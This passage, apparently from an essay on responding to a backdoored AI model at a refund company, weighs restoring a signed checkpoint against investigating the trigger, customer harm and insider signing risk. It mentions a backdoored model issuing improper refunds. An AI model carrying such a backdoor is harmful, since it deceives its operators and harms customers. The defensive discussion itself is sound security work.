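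This argument is sound for many incidents. If the refund company has a signed checkpoint from before the intrusion, it should restore that checkpoint immediately, and it may never need to identify the trigger. But restoring the model does not show which customers received improper refunds, whether the company owes anyone compensation, or whether the public base model was already backdoored. Signature checks also do not stop an insider who is authorised to sign.

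Prevention and investigation use many of the same records, so the company doesn't have to choose strictly between them. The signed checkpoint that lets the company recover is also the trusted original that an examiner needs. Keeping older checkpoints and a few clean fine-tunes adds a modest cost. The company needs to save these records before an incident, but it can decide afterward whether a full examination is worth paying for.
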